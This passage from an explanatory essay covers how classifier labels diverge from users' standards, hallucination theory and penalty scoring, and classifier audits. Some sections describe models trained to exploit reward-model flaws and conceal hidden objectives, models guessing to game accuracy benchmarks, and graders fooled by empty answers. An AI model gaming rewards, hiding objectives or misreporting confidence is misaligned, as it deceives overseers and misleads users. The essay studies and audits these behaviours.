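The argument works less well for what happens inside a model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without being told the rules or shown a board. A second classifier, called a probe, could predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. If researchers edit this activity and the predicted moves change to suit the altered board, the model is using the activity to keep track of the game.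 A state that recorded a black square as white would then lead to illegal moves and a higher loss, so on a function-based theory of content it would be an error by the model's own standard. A pretrained model can therefore misrepresent the world wherever an accurate picture helps to predict text, which excludes cases where the writers of the text were mistaken.

A more practical objection is that chatbots go through further training, which changes the internal criterion.

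| Stage | What serves as the label | How a confident falsehood fares |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in a text | Well, if writers often repeat it |
| Training on preferences | The answer that a rater liked better | Well, if the rater doesn't notice |
| Training on correct answers | Whether the answer passes a check | Badly, but often no worse than "I don't know" |

When a developer has trained a model on correct answers, a wrong date fails a standard the developer applied, and nobody can defend it as a good prediction of text. It is less clear whether training on human preferences applies the same standard. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of this training on false answers as still debated. "It was only predicting text"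 is therefore usually a poor excuse for a finished chatbot's false answer, but the chatbot's training did not necessarily reward true answers.

### From sorting statements to making them

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations as classification errors. Its main result applies to a model straight after pretraining, and it holds even if every training text is true.

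They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Any language model can serve as a classifier of validity if we count a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. To test this classifier, they use a mixture in which half the texts come from the true training distribution and half are errors picked at random. They then prove that

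err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in the text the model generates, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"), and δ measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often such texts really occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

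The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If an error scores above the threshold, the model generates it with probability at least 1/|E|, which is twice its weight in the test. If a valid text scores below the threshold, the model has failed to learn it. A calibrated model still generates texts from below the threshold as often as they really occur. Since it gives each valid text there so little probability, most of what it generates from that region must be false.

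For example, suppose there are 1,000 people who come up equally often. The model has learned 800 of their birthdays, and for the other 200 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The classifier accepts the 800 learned birthdays and rejects everything else, including 200 true statements, so it gets 10% of the test wrong. This model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is 0, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

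Kalai and colleagues offer a way to estimate how many facts a model failed to learn, though nobody can list which ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. It also explains why models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since capitals appear in the data many times.

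Some errors have causes other than facts missing from the training data. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives words in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted one D.

The proof depends on what counts as a valid text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only when it produces something absent from Wikipedia, even if Wikipedia is wrong. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training texts contain no falsehoods, so their theorem does not cover the astronaut case, where the model errs because it learned its texts too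 well. They expect the falsehoods in real training data to lead to more errors.

### Why a test of accuracy favours guessing

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to train models this way, because they compare models on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, guessing can't lower a model's score and may raise it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

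*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions under two ways of marking.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
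| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but it made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. A user who acts on the answers would probably prefer GPT-5-mini, and would do better still to ignore both models on questions this hard, since a model that never answered would score 0 in the last row. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gave a similar comparison, in which one model had 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate, and the other had 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate.

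### A price for wrong answers

Exams have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

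p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. This is the same arithmetic that gave the hospital its threshold for calling a doctor. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint has 2, which is a misprint; a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above a confidence of two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score under plain accuracy | Expected score with t = 0.75 | Better choice with t = 0.75 |
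|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | +0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 | Answer |

The *Nature* version also describes the rule as a reward for abstaining. A correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t. If t is 0.75 and the model's confidence is 0.6, answering earns 0.6 on average and abstaining earns 0.75, so abstaining is still the better choice.

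Kalai and colleagues argue that a test should state its penalty for errors because no single penalty suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the test doesn't state a penalty, a model that guesses when unsure and one that abstains are each right by some standard. When the penalty is stated, a good model can adjust to it, guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

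In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models, with and without a simple safeguard: the model answered each question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Each cell of the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
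| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Adding the safeguard would have lowered a developer's ranking on the ordinary accuracy test but raised it on the test with a stated penalty. The middle column is weaker evidence, because there the researchers replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The penalty also produced much of the effect without being stated. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without telling the model, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

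With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. They abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

### Objections, and attempts to use the rule

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation. It argues that a model never chooses whether to answer, because it only computes the next token, so incentives can affect only the style of its output. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. The difference between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini is hard to dismiss as style. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's measured confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of other predictors, such as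 the difficulty of the question. A scoring rule can reward this behavior whether or not we call it a choice.

A better objection is that the theory fails to distinguish two reasons for a false answer. The model may lack the fact, or it may have learned that admitting it doesn't know isn't rewarded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do no experiment to separate them. A penalty for false answers can address the second cause but can't supply a missing fact.

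Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 mathematical result showing that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. A program that declines to answer a question that has an answer fails to match the ground truth, but it doesn't state a falsehood. Most users would regard declining to answer and stating a falsehood as different failures.

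Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model could do well when the penalty for a wrong answer is stated and still guess in ordinary conversation. They also concede that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out useful replies such as "probably in the autumn".

Some evaluators already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" that Anthropic used in its 2026 report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model. The score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the rule for both training and testing. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so an answer with probability p of being correct is worth p − 0.85 on average. *I-CALM* (2026)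 leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs in the prompt, along with instructions about confidence.

Getting a model to follow the threshold is harder than stating it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, who varied the threshold during training, stated it in each prompt and scored answers by the rule. The model's hallucination rate stayed much the same whatever the threshold. A model that abstains more often would score better under a penalty even if it ignored the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) therefore gives open models the same rule in several wordings and measures their confidence in each answer to check whether they abstain on the right questions.

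### Models that grade and filter other models

Many of these tests, and much of the training, use another model to grade the answers. The grader is a classifier with its own labels, and it may reward something other than a good answer.

Take a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and if raters preferred answer a to answer b, the usual loss is

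−log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices minimizes its loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher. It then predicts its labels as well as possible, but a chatbot trained to raise its score will write longer answers even though no user asked for them. The same can happen with confidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, reward models learn this preference, and using a language model as the judge makes the problem worse.

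Graders also make mistakes on questions that have a definite right answer. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes mark long but incorrect answers to mathematical problems as correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that judges would often accept a response that contained no answer, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". Such openings usually come before real solutions, which makes them a shortcut in the sense used earlier. The researchers trained a judge that was harder to fool by adding training examples that consisted only of an opening and were labelled as wrong.

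A written marking scheme can have the same effect as a biased label. WildBench, the one test of the ten that could give some credit for "I don't know", uses a model to mark answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A model that followed these instructions exactly could score a partly invented answer higher than an honest "I don't know".

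A lenient grader can make guessing worthwhile despite the penalty for errors. With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 and a confidence of 0.7, a guess has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so the model should abstain. If the grader accepts one in five wrong answers, the guess gains one point 76% of the time and loses three points 24% of the time. Its expected score rises to 0.76 − 0.72, or +0.04, and the model does better by guessing. Anyone who adopts the scoring rule should therefore have people check a sample of the accepted answers.

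Content filters are classifiers that block harmful text before it reaches a chatbot or a user. Certain words are common in texts that people have labelled as breaking a policy, so a filter can score well by looking for those words. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested filters against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions. The test used 339 harmless texts containing words that are typical of attacks. The accuracy of leading filters fell to about 60%, which means they wrongly blocked about 40% of the texts.

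### Finding a hidden objective

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate mistakes, where an AI system doesn't know that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. One of their examples of misalignment is a confident answer that stands up to human scrutiny even though the system knows it is incorrect. They use "know" very broadly, and even count a bias that training has made instinctive. Mistakes and misalignment could produce the same wrong answer, so an auditor has to look beyond the answer to tell which occurred.

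In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give high ratings to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws but not others. The model went on to exploit flaws that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned something general, roughly "do whatever reward models rate highly", and not just a list of habits.

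Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three worked out the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. One team is too few to show that limited access caused the failure, but the result suggests that a customer who audits a bought model only through its chat window could miss such an objective.

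*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the exercise into a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring too readily to the user or secretly favouring a particular country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well in separate tests didn't help the agent. It did best with tools that use other models to write many varied prompts, and these tools need no access to the internals of the model under investigation. This finding fits poorly with a simple reading of the four teams' results, though an AI agent and a team of people may be good at different things.

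A planted objective resembles an unplanned one in some ways, since real reward models have flaws that ordinary training could teach a model to exploit. But researchers who plant an objective know what it is, so they can tell whether an auditor has found it, and the auditor has good reason to expect one. An objective that arises by accident may be a loose collection of tendencies that no single sentence describes. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it were also easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. Marks and colleagues used documents, whereas an unplanned objective would more probably come from rewarded examples, so their teams may have had an easier task than a real auditor would.

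*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* studies a tendency that nobody planted in the model, the production of false citations. It compares requests about obscure but real works with requests that have no true answer. The model is about equally unable to supply the citation in both cases, but an honest reply would differ between them. The study examines whether false citations become more common with further training, whether a change to the prompt affects them, whether the model's internal state differs when it produces one, and whether they follow some surface feature that looks like quality. Because there is no planted answer to check against, an auditor has to judge from indirect evidence whether training rewarded the appearance of a source.

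## Deciding whether success in training supports the user's standard, and what to change

The office's spam filter agrees with the labels on 95% of test messages. Three premises must hold for that figure to show that the filter does what the staff want: the labels must track the target, the learned rule must track the labels for reasons that will persist, and the conditions of use must resemble those of the test.

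### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence for it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The label tracks the target | A panel's verdicts on a random sample; agreement with records that other people collected | Faulty labels, especially if they are concentrated in one group or kind of case |
| The learned rule tracks the label for reasons that persist | Good results on conflict cases; a plausible reason why the cue goes with the target | A shortcut, or a real sign of the target that later becomes rare |
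| Use resembles the test | A trial in the place of use; a comparison of the two populations | New kinds of case, new users, or people who tamper with the input |

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) divides the threats to a prediction tool in much the same way, into problems with its target, input attributes and population. One of its examples is child welfare screening, in which hotline workers decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate.

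They suggest examining the label by imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. A hotline worker might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year, but no agency has a record of that. An agency can record whether someone reports the family again, but people also report families in which nothing is wrong, and they report poor families and families of colour more often than other families at the same level of risk. The agency can also record whether a child is later taken into care, but only for families it has investigated.

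Records from outside the agency can support such a label. Coston and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk that a child will be removed from home. In that study, children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. Hospital staff don't decide on removals, so their records are better evidence than a second record from the same agency, but they are weak evidence about neglect that causes no injury.

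The second premise can fail even when the model uses a real sign of the target. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a classifier that learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as fever and loss of smell. Because the virus mutates, fewer patients may have those symptoms a few years later, and a rule that was sensible when the model learned it would then be out of date.

### How far a test score can be from the user's error rate

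Suppose that the test messages and the future messages come from the same population. The office can then limit how far the filter's error rate by the staff's standard departs from its error rate against the labels. If f(x) differs from g(x), then either f(x) differs from y or y differs from g(x), because otherwise all three would be equal. Therefore

P(f ≠ g) ≤ P(f ≠ y) + P(y ≠ g)

The same argument with y and g exchanged gives P(f ≠ y) ≤ P(f ≠ g) + P(y ≠ g). Together they give

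|P(f ≠ g) − P(f ≠ y)| ≤ P(y ≠ g)

so the gap between the two error rates is never larger than the share of faulty labels.

The office's filter disagreed with the labels on 5% of messages, and the panel's review implied that 7.2% of the labels were faulty. The true error rate therefore lies between 2.2% and 12.2%, and the direct estimate of 9.2% falls within that range. Because there are only two classes, the office can also calculate the rate exactly. The filter disagreed with a faulty label, and was therefore right, on 1.5% of messages. Adding 5% and 7.2% counts each of these messages twice, although none is an error, so the true rate is 5% + 7.2% − 2 × 1.5%, or 9.2%.

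An office that has a direct estimate doesn't need the bound. It is more useful when someone has audited a set of labels once and other people then use them to test new filters. With 7.2% of labels faulty, a filter with a test error of 1% has a true error between 6.2% and 8.2%, while a filter with a test error of 8% could have a true error anywhere from 0.8% to 15.2%. The test can't show which is better. (The 7.2% is itself an estimate from a sample, with a margin of about 3 points, so the real limits are wider.)

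Faulty labels matter more when mistakes have unequal costs. If the worst mistake costs C, faulty labels can change the average cost per case by as much as C · P(y ≠ g). For the hospital that counted a missed emergency as 50 unnecessary calls, faulty labels for 1% of 10,000 patients could hide a cost equal to 5,000 unnecessary calls. The hospital's best rule had a total cost of 1,490, so even a 1% label error rate could hide more harm than all the mistakes the hospital had counted.

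### When the cases change

A low overall error rate can hide a group for whom the classifier always fails. If a group makes up a share s of the cases, its error rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by s, up to 100%. With an overall rate of 9.2%, the classifier could misfile every message for a department that receives 9% of the office's mail.

The bound also stops applying when the filter moves. Suppose newsletters that people asked for make up 5% of the first office's mail, and the filter junks them all. They account for 5 of the 9.2 percentage points, and the remaining 4.2 come from the other 95% of the mail, where the error rate is about 4.4%. In a second office, where such newsletters make up a quarter of the mail, the error rate would be

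0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 4.4% ≈ 28%

This is far above the limit of 12.2%, which the first office calculated from its own mail. If the second office's staff also mark newsletters as spam, the classifier may still score well on a new test against their labels.

The calculation is a simple case of a method Coston and colleagues recommend when unlabelled cases from the new setting are available. It weights each old case by how common its kind is in the new setting divided by how common it was in the old one. Here a newsletter counts five times and any other message about 0.8 times. The method assumes that the filter's error rate on each kind of message is the same in both offices. It can't help with a kind of fraud that the first office never received, because there are no old cases to weight.

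Many datasets are unrepresentative from the start because someone's decision determined which outcomes were recorded. Coston and colleagues cite a study by Kallus and Zhou of police stops in New York, which showed that error rates can be equal across groups among the people police stopped but still differ across groups among all the city's residents. In consumer lending, an earlier study by Coston and others found that measuring only approved applicants understated how unequally a model treated different groups of applicants.

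### Agreement that might be a coincidence

Cappelen and Dever doubt that agreement on past cases is worth much, even before the population changes. Their stop sign program blinks in response to S, the unknown property that separated its training photographs. They hold that we have reason to expect a correlation to continue when we think some causal structure produced it. They argue that the known link from S to the blink "trumps" the connection with stop signs that we were hoping for, and leaves only a coincidental match.

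Even if S causes the blink, it doesn't follow that the blink matches stop signs only by coincidence. Stop signs may themselves cause photographs to have S, since a red octagon in front of a camera produces a distinctive pattern of pixels. The sign would then cause the blink through S, so both would be causes. The argument is still right that success in training doesn't show whether this chain exists, or whether it would hold on a different street.

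The main reply is that tested reliability is enough. Ratti and Zuchowski develop it from a comparison with medicine made by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. But a trial shows only that a certain dose helps certain patients in a certain way, so a doctor has to judge whether the next patient is similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore separate a classifier's reliability in its original setting from its reliability in a new one, which depends on whether the new setting falls within the tested conditions.

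Random sampling strengthens this reply. Suppose the office draws 300 messages at random from its mail and the panel finds no errors in how the filter classified them. A filter with a true error rate of 1% would get this result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably below 1%. The office can conclude this without knowing what property its filter responds to.

Cappelen and Dever's imaginary engineer, Alfred, would be content with such results. He compares his programs to hammers, and cares only that drivers swerve when his pedestrian detector beeps. Real engineers have argued about a similar question. In a 2017 talk, Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy, and said alchemy was acceptable for sharing photographs but not for systems that govern health care. Yann LeCun of Facebook replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains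 them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

Rahimi was right that the stakes matter, but so does the setting in which the classifier is used. Tested reliability is convincing when new cases come from the source that supplied the test, errors soon come to light, and nobody gains by causing them. A filter that sorts one office's routine mail comes close to meeting these conditions, although spammers try to get past it. Cappelen and Dever's worry is convincing for a car that will encounter stickers and weather that no test included, and for the COVID-19 classifiers that lost half their performance on X-rays from elsewhere. In such cases it is worth the effort to find out what S is, because that can show where S will stop matching the target.

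### Whether anyone should use the classifier

A classifier can meet its user's standard and still be the wrong thing to use. Coston and colleagues hold that justified use requires at least validity, value alignment and reliability. Value alignment means that the system is compatible with the values of the people it affects, such as fairness and privacy, and reliability means that its results stay consistent over time and in different conditions. They treat validity as a prerequisite because it is hard to judge whether a tool is fair without knowing what it predicts. They also criticise checklists for confirming that developers have completed every step before release, since these assume there will be a release. Their protocol is meant to help people decide whether an algorithm is appropriate in the setting at all.

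Khlaaf uses automated driving to show how a user's requirement differs from a safety requirement. The user needs the car to get into the correct lane before a turn. Safety requires that it not cross into a lane if doing so would make another road user brake, speed up or swerve sharply. A test of how often the car reaches the correct lane would not measure whether it meets the safety requirement.

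*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes debates about AI ethics for often assuming that the systems work. It examines 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, including impossible tasks, engineering faults, breakdowns after deployment and false claims by sellers. The cases came from a list compiled by journalists, so they are better evidence of how systems fail than of how often they fail.

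In 2014, the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain had paid others to sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for more cheats. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, and it began cancelling visas before asking anyone who could. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the "invalid" results, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were wrong. Of 12,500 people who appealed their immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

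Raji and colleagues argue that if a product doesn't work, nobody needs to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. This is persuasive in extreme cases, such as a face recognition pilot that New York's transit authority went ahead with despite a reported error rate of 100%. But most classifiers work for some people and purposes, so the user also has to consider what could be changed.

### Choosing a remedy

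| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New label | The label departs from the target | Qualified people may have to produce it, and some targets leave no record |
| New loss or threshold | The labels are sound, but the costliest errors are too common | Fewer errors of one kind usually mean more of the other |
| New data | A cue goes with the class in training but not in use | More data of the same kind won't help |
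| Abstention | The model is usually unsure when it is wrong | A shortcut can produce confident errors |
| Narrower use | The tool works only in some settings | Someone has to enforce the limits |
| Corrected expectations | The tool works, but users misunderstand its outputs | Users may not read the correction |
| Withdrawal | No remedy makes the tool better than the alternative | Users lose whatever it did well |

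Changing the label can have a large effect. In the care programme, a new label reduced Black patients' excess illness at a given score by 84%. No threshold could have done this, because the scores ranked patients by the wrong property. Ratti and Zuchowski recommend collecting data from several hospitals and types of equipment to break the link between a cue and the class.

Changing a classifier's outputs takes fewer resources than retraining it. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) adds two small models to an ordinary image classifier. The first uses the probabilities the classifier gives to each class to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The second predicts whether a suspected error is a minor confusion, such as one benign skin condition for another, or a dangerous one between benign and malignant. If it predicts a dangerous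 error, the software switches from a benign answer to the most probable malignant class, or the reverse. For example, if the classifier gives 45% to an ordinary mole, 10% to another benign condition, 30% to melanoma and 15% to another cancer, the answer changes from "mole" to "melanoma".

| Images | Fall in dangerous errors | Suspected errors that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (confusing the two species counts as dangerous) | 7.7% | 62% |
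| Skin lesions | 34.1% | 66% |
| Prostate tissue | 12.6% | 49% |

On the skin images, this implies a drop from about 220 dangerous errors to about 145 among 1,512 images. But missed cancers and false alarms count equally as dangerous errors, so a clinic can't tell how many more cancers the method would catch. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates compared their error detector with a simple rule that flags low-confidence answers. A clinic would also want it compared with lowering the threshold for "malignant", which would target missed cancers directly.

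Abstention passes difficult cases to a person. Suppose a loan officer's review costs the bank 1,000 and always gives the right answer. With costs of 50,000 for a missed default and 5,000 for a wrongly refused loan, the bank should use the review when

p · 50,000 > 1,000 and (1 − p) · 5,000 > 1,000

that is, when the probability of default is between 2% and 80%. That range could include most applicants, in which case the bank would save little work. Real officers also make mistakes, which narrows the range. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, combines abstention with an ensemble of models, so that the models' consistency with one another matters as well as the score. This would help where retrained copies disagree about a person. It would not help with the office's newsletters if every copy learned to junk them with confidence.

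Khlaaf proposes narrowing a tool's use with an "operational design domain", an idea borrowed from automated driving that describes the conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. It gives an auditor definite limits within which to look for hazards. But writing the limits down doesn't enforce them. Raji and colleagues cite a report that police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches. Software that rejected such photographs would have been more effective than an instruction not to use them.

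Correcting users' expectations is the right remedy when the tool is sound and people misunderstand it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes many risks from AI products to misunderstandings about what they can do and to poor guidance on how to use them. It also matters whether users see the guidance. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition service at its default setting, and the service falsely matched 28 members to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and left the advice to change them in manuals that users did not read. A safer default would have protected users who did not read the manuals.

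Withdrawal is the right choice when no other change would make the tool better than doing without it. Raji and colleagues consider many predictive policing tools practically impossible to get right, because accurate data on when and where crimes occur will never exist. A single dangerous feature can also lead to withdrawal. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could switch off with a wave, after tests showed they might do so by accident.

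The office doesn't need to go that far. It can use its subscription records to relabel the newsletters, then retrain the filter. Until then, it can send anything with an unsubscribe link to a separate folder that staff check once a week.

### What the audit report must state

Ratti and Zuchowski group what developers should report about a classifier into the conditions in which it is reliable, its performance, and its intended uses. The conditions include who can use it competently, the hardware and software it needs, and where its data came from. They draw on reporting guidelines for medical AI. According to one of these, unclear instructions can make it impossible to tell whether a person or the system caused an error.

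An auditor who has compared the internal and external criteria can say more. The report should state:

- the user's criterion, including the cost of each kind of error and the date someone wrote it down
- what the label records, who produced it, and the estimated share of faulty labels
- the error rate by the user's criterion, with its margin, both overall and for the worst group
- which cues the auditor tested, and which plausible ones nobody has tested
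- the exact copy of the model, the population and the period, and which changes would require a new test
- the recommended remedy, and who is responsible for carrying it out.

For the office, "95% accurate" would become something like "About 9% of messages went to the wrong folder, give or take 3 points. The filter junks nearly all newsletters, including those staff requested. It would need a new test before being installed in another office."

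### Who answers for a "bug"

When a mismatch is found, the organisation responsible may call it a bug, which usually means a fault in the code. The standard from which Khlaaf takes the definition of failure also distinguishes errors from faults. An error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the form the error takes in the software. The filter's code may have no faults, since the filter junks newsletters because staff marked them as spam.

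One way to decide whether an output is due to a bug is to ask whether correct code would have produced it from the same labels, loss and data. If not, perhaps because a program mixed up two columns of data, "bug" is a fair description and the developer should answer for it. If correct code would have produced the same output, the cause was somebody's decision. Even a real bug is not just bad luck, because software failures, as Khlaaf notes, are systematic. Unlike the random failure of a worn part, they can recur until someone changes the design or whatever else caused them.

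Responsibility for a decision can be assigned according to which of the three premises failed. Whoever chose or approved the label should be responsible if it doesn't match the target. A developer who had the data to find a shortcut but didn't look should be responsible for the shortcut. A customer who uses a tool on a population it was never tested on should be responsible for that use, unless the seller said it would work there.

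This division works only if the people responsible can question the results. In 2011 Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental disabilities. When some recipients suddenly lost much of their allowance, the ACLU asked how the state had calculated it and learned that the formula was a trade secret. A court later ordered its disclosure. The developers had discarded two-thirds of the records because of errors and data that made no sense, and built the formula on the rest. People who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question a result.

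Raji and colleagues explain that under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived. So a seller who promised something the classifier couldn't do would gain little by blaming a bug. The commission can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury, though this power is more controversial. Neither power would be much help to someone in Idaho whose own state had set the limit.

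Some outputs result from chance rather than from a bug or a decision. If two copies of a model differ only in their random seed, one may refuse an applicant whom the other would accept. Cooper connects this arbitrariness with due process and legal rules against arbitrary decisions. An organisation that knows copies of its model disagree about an applicant can't justify a refusal by saying that the software worked as designed.

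Correcting a classifier also doesn't help people its outputs have already harmed. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged over 20,000 unemployment benefit cases as fraud. One of the people it flagged, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Whoever is responsible for a mismatch therefore has to find and correct the earlier decisions it affected, as well as change the model.
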